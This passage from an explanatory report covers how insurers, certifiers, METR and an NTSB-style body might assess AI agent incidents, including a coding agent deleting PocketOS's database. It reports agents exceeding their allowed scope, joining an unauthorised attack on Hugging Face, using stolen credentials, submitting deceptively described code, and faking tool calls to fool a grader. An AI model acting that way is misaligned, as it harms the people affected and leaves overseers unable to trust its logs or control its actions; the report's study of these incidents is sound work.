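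The same imbalance could arise in a civil claim over an agent, where the developer holds the records of past failures, so an English claimant should ask for those records as well as the incident log. The presumption might help show that Cursor's software saved the delete command correctly. It shouldn't extend to the reasons the agent wrote beside the command, because a logging system that works correctly can still record a false explanation.

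## How do insurers and auditors reach a finding without a trial?

An insurance adjuster can use evidence that a judge would exclude, and often pays a claim without deciding whether anybody was careless. Suppose PocketOS had two policies when the agent deleted its database. A cyber policy covered its own losses, and a technology errors-and-omissions policy covered claims by customers who lost money because its software or services failed. The adjuster would have six questions to answer:

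| Question | Main evidence | Does the standard of care matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy cover this kind of loss? | The policy's wording | No |
| Does an exclusion for AI apply? | The log, which shows whether an AI system was involved | No |
| What caused PocketOS's own loss? | The agent's log and Railway's records | Usually not, because insurance covers ordinary carelessness |
| Is PocketOS liable to the rental firms? | Contracts, the log and an engineer's opinion | Yes, if they allege negligence |
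| How much should the insurer pay? | Accounts and outage times | Only for what PocketOS did to limit the loss afterwards |
| Can the insurer recover the money from somebody else? | The evidence a lawsuit would need | Yes, if the claim is for negligence |

### Does the policy cover an agent's mistake?

Most older policies don't mention AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, cyber policies could cover data breaches involving AI, and technology errors-and-omissions policies could cover liability for software failures. Another law firm, Jones Day (2026), adds that cyber or property policies may cover income lost when an AI system fails.

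The PocketOS deletion might still fall outside a cyber policy. Some policies cover an outage only if a security breach caused it, and there may have been no breach, because the agent used a working token while doing a job for the customer. Others also cover "system failure", which can include an employee's accidental deletion, but PocketOS would have to argue that an agent's mistake counts too.

A general liability policy would probably not help. The standard American form covers damage to tangible property and states that electronic data isn't tangible. The best-known AI exclusions apply to general liability policies, so they would have made little difference to PocketOS.

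The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) printed the wording:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
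- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from policies for products and completed work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the form for CG 35 08, defines generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, including code. Claude Opus 4.6 clearly fits this definition. A self-driving car might also fit if steering counts as a response, although few people would call it generative AI.

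The words "arising out of" don't require the AI to have been careless or to have been the main cause. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, warns that CG 40 47 may apply when AI is only one contributing factor. Suppose an agent orders the wrong part for a lift, a mechanic fits it without checking, and a passenger is hurt. The insurer could refuse to pay even if any competent mechanic would have noticed the mistake.

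Some insurers' own exclusions are broader than the ISO forms. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes one that excludes claims "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes an "absolute" exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions. It excludes claims over the use of AI and over a failure to notice AI-made content from somebody else. An exclusion like this would hurt PocketOS far more, because it would remove coverage under the policy most likely to pay the rental firms.

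It would also put PocketOS in an awkward position, because PocketOS would want to prove that the agent caused the loss if it sued Cursor, but would rather blame the missing delay at Railway when claiming on its own policy. Under such broad wording, blaming Railway might not help. In most American states the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, but here the log would make that easy.

Nobody yet knows how common these exclusions will become. In July 2026 a lawyer told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to adopt them quickly, though some might prefer to charge extra for the risk. No leading court decision had interpreted the exclusions by then.

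### Working out what to pay

If no exclusion applies, the adjuster can calculate PocketOS's own loss without judging the agent. Suppose the policy pays for lost income after a 12-hour waiting period, and PocketOS loses $1,000 an hour. For a 30-hour outage, the policy covers 18 hours, or $18,000. The insurer adds $12,000 for restoring records, subtracts a $5,000 deductible, and pays $25,000. Leaving a powerful token in a project file wouldn't normally reduce the payment, since businesses buy insurance partly against their own mistakes.

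But PocketOS's statements to the insurer when it bought the policy could matter a great deal. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy because the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the company agreed. If PocketOS said that it kept backups separate from its live data, the insurer might try the same. In many states, even an innocent misstatement is grounds for cancelling a policy if it affected the insurer's underwriting decision.

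The standard of care matters more when the rental firms claim against PocketOS, but it affects the size of a settlement more than it decides the outcome. Suppose the firms claim $100,000, the insurer's lawyers give them a 40 percent chance of winning, and a defence would cost $30,000. Fighting the claim would cost the insurer 0.4 × $100,000 + $30,000 = $70,000 on average, so it should settle for anything less. If new evidence halved the firms' chance of winning, the average cost of fighting would fall only to $50,000. A settlement is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, and American federal courts generally won't admit one to prove that the claim was valid.

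To estimate that chance, an adjuster will usually ask an engineer what a competent business would have done. The engineer applies the human comparator, using the log, the company's settings and their own experience as evidence. This costs much less than replaying the incident or testing peer models, which would be hard to justify for a $25,000 claim.

### Recovering the money

After paying, the insurer can take over PocketOS's right to sue whoever caused the loss, through what is called subrogation. To win that suit, it would have to prove things it didn't have to establish before paying, including a breach of the standard of care if it sues for negligence.

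The insurer generally gets only the rights its customer had. Software contracts commonly limit damages to a year's fees. If PocketOS paid $200 a month for its coding tool under such a contract, the insurer could recover at most $2,400, however badly the agent behaved. PocketOS presumably had no contract with Anthropic, so no such limit would apply, but the rule against negligence claims for purely financial loss might still block a claim. Many insurers will therefore pay without ever investigating the developer.

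This weakens the idea that insurance will make developers more careful. In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) hope that insurers will reward safety by tying premiums to standards and certification. That should influence deployers who buy policies, but it will influence developers only if deployers choose safer agents to get cheaper insurance, or if developers need insurance themselves. Weil and colleagues propose compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, which would help with the second condition.

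### Cover that ignores fault

Performance cover pays when a model misses an agreed performance target, whether or not anyone was careless. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold it since 2018 under the name aiSure. The company that sells the AI guarantees its customer a level of performance, such as a maximum error rate. Munich Re examines the model and its test results before setting a price. If the model misses the target, the seller compensates the customer and Munich Re reimburses the seller.

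Suppose the seller of a coding agent guarantees no more than one wrong file operation in 1,000. (These figures are invented.) The agent performs 40,000 operations in three months, so the guarantee allows 40 errors. It makes 58, and the insurer pays $500 for each of the 18 extra errors, or $9,000 in total. Nobody has to decide what a reasonable agent would have done in any of the 58 cases.

The target needs a margin for chance. An agent with a true error rate of one in 1,000 would make more than 40 errors about 46 percent of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.7 in 1,000 would do so about 1 percent of the time. A sensible seller would therefore promise a higher error rate than its tests suggest.

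This cover would not help after an incident like the PocketOS deletion. An agent whose only serious error in three months was destroying a company's database would easily meet the target, so the policy would pay nothing. A contract could instead guarantee that the agent never deletes a live database without approval, but the insurer would have little data for pricing a promise about a single event.

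Armilla, a start-up, has sold a mixture of the two kinds of cover through Lloyd's of London since 2025. Its policy covers legal claims, but only if the AI performed worse than expected when the policy began. A chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95 percent at that point to 85 percent could qualify. Because the policy compares the AI with its own earlier record, an agent that had always been reckless would meet the standard, unless the insurer noticed before selling the policy.

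Insurers also have to worry about many claims arriving together. Weil and colleagues warn that if there are few developers, a single model's failure could affect many applications. An insurer with 1,000 independent policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim in a year, can expect about ten claims that year. If all 1,000 customers use the same model and an update makes it worse, they could all claim in the same week.

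### Certifying an agent

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up that also arranges insurance for certified agents, launched it in 2025. The standard covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. A certificate lasts a year, but outside testers must check at least every three months whether the agent resists attacks, makes things up or uses its tools unsafely. Certified companies must also restrict unsafe tool calls and log their agents' actions and outputs so that incidents can be investigated.

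These requirements fit the PocketOS deletion quite well. A tester might have given the agent a token with more permissions than it needed and watched whether the agent used them, and the log would have recorded what it did. Auditors compare the evidence, which is test results and documents, with a written list of controls, as in a conventional security audit.

An auditor can confirm that a company keeps logs without confirming that they are complete or that anyone reads them. Quarterly tests can also miss a change of model between tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company benefits from both certification and insurance, so it has an interest in certifying many agents. It also has a reason to be strict, because its insurance business will suffer if certified agents keep causing losses.

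### What METR can see and publish

The nonprofit METR investigates why a model misbehaved and whether it would do so again. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists questions METR thinks an investigation should answer, including whether the agent deceived people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's fix addresses the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

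METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's hacking incidents initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic is giving METR transcripts from inside and outside the incident periods, and its employees may share confidential information. Before METR began, Anthropic found the transcripts that led to the fourth incident while assembling material for the investigation.

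On 23 November 2026, METR's list of publications, *Updates*, included no report on these incidents or on the UK AI Security Institute's incident, for which the institute is sharing transcripts with METR. The published findings on the institute's incident still come from the institute and from Anthropic. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported Anthropic's assessment in October.

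METR has finished one such investigation, into the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents wanted to pass a hacking test, and many had impossible tasks. They wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they researched how to falsify them. The investigators found faked tool calls in at least 7 percent of the transcripts. All the fakes they found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out that some agents had successfully edited or deleted their logs.

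OpenAI first offered the three investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice after they raised problems with the data. They spent six days there in total. The extra time mattered because they learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", a word all over the message board, was an agent's name and not a stage of a project.

OpenAI set the dates and the seven questions. It excluded its response to the incident and the agents' later compromise of the company's infrastructure. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought, so they could describe what the agents did. But they could not run the research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, so they had little means of testing what would have stopped them.

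There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the other 5 percent of the agents. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the model's review didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Another copy of the model then suggested that the first review might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the submission. The investigators say a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such errors.

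METR mostly judges an agent's conduct against what the developer and the task allowed, which is closest to using the developer's specification as the standard. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators could cite instructions that permitted only one way of solving each task, and chains of thought in which agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. This is good evidence of misbehaviour, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to prevent it.

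### Is METR independent enough?

METR took no payment from OpenAI, apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation. But Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies. They didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and say this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing the report, but they stand by their conclusions.

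SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR's staff. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

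The comparison with auditors is fair, but shareholders can choose among several large accounting firms, whereas few organisations could investigate a frontier model. People who can investigate these models are also likely to know people who build them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) does rule out evaluators who own shares in the company they evaluate. The company's power to revoke access is a more serious problem than friendships, which an investigator can disclose, because the investigator can do little if the company stops cooperating.

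Reviewers' formal freedom to publish has improved. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it neither did so nor redacted anything. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team nearly the same access as employees. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the company gave up the veto and kept only a right to redact certain categories of information, such as customers' data and details of model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

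Practice has been less open. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this information could help other developers advance faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. That assessment was about the speed of research, where trade secrets are unavoidable. If Anthropic redacted a report on the hacking incidents as heavily, readers would have to take METR's conclusions on trust.

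### The NTSB's model

The NTSB can investigate a transport accident without anyone's permission. It can subpoena evidence, but it also lets the companies involved take part, because they understand their own machines. The NTSB has named Waymo and the local police as parties to its investigation of the Santa Monica crash. It aims to determine the probable cause and recommend ways to prevent similar crashes. NHTSA is separately investigating possible defects.

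Under federal regulations, NTSB investigations have no opposing sides and do not determine liability or blame. A party can't send a lawyer or an insurer's representative to take part. The NTSB can remove a party that breaks the rules, as it did with Tesla in 2018 for releasing information about a fatal crash during the investigation. METR can't do anything comparable to an AI company, which can end METR's access.

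"Without blame" describes the purpose of an NTSB investigation more than its findings. Most readers would see blame in its findings on the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver looking at a phone instead of the road. It also listed Uber's poor safety procedures, the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and weak state oversight.

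But the NTSB did not have to divide responsibility between them, or decide whether each precaution was worth its cost. A similar report on PocketOS could name the agent's failure to check the volume, the powerful token, the missing delay and the location of the backups. It could recommend a remedy for each without choosing a comparator. The evidence would be the log, the companies' settings and tests of whether each remedy would have stopped the deletion.

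### Should a court see the findings?

American law bars claimants and defendants from using the NTSB's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages. They can still use the NTSB's factual reports as evidence. Its investigators may testify about what they found but may not give opinions on the cause, so the parties have to hire their own experts for those opinions.

No similar law protects METR's work. A claimant could try to call its researchers as witnesses or subpoena their notes, and a confidentiality agreement would not automatically prevent this. An Anthropic engineer who tells METR that the company ignored a warning may also create evidence against Anthropic, since the hearsay exemption for an opposing party's statements can cover what its employees say. The company's lawyers could reasonably advise engineers to say less, which would leave the next investigators with less information.

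The argument for letting courts use the findings is that victims may have no other way to learn what happened. One of the rental firms couldn't search Anthropic's training records, and few claimants could afford to examine more than 1,000 long transcripts. If a developer could give METR everything and then keep METR's findings out of court, cooperating with an investigation would also help it limit lawsuits.

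The NTSB's division between facts and opinions would be a reasonable compromise. Courts could see the prompts, transcripts and settings, but not METR's opinion that a model was reckless. Replays are harder to classify, because the number of harmful runs looks like a fact but depends on what the investigators chose to change and how they graded the results. Developers would also have to hand over the original records. Claimants in a plane crash can manage without the NTSB's opinion because they can examine the wreckage, but a developer holds most of the evidence about its own model.
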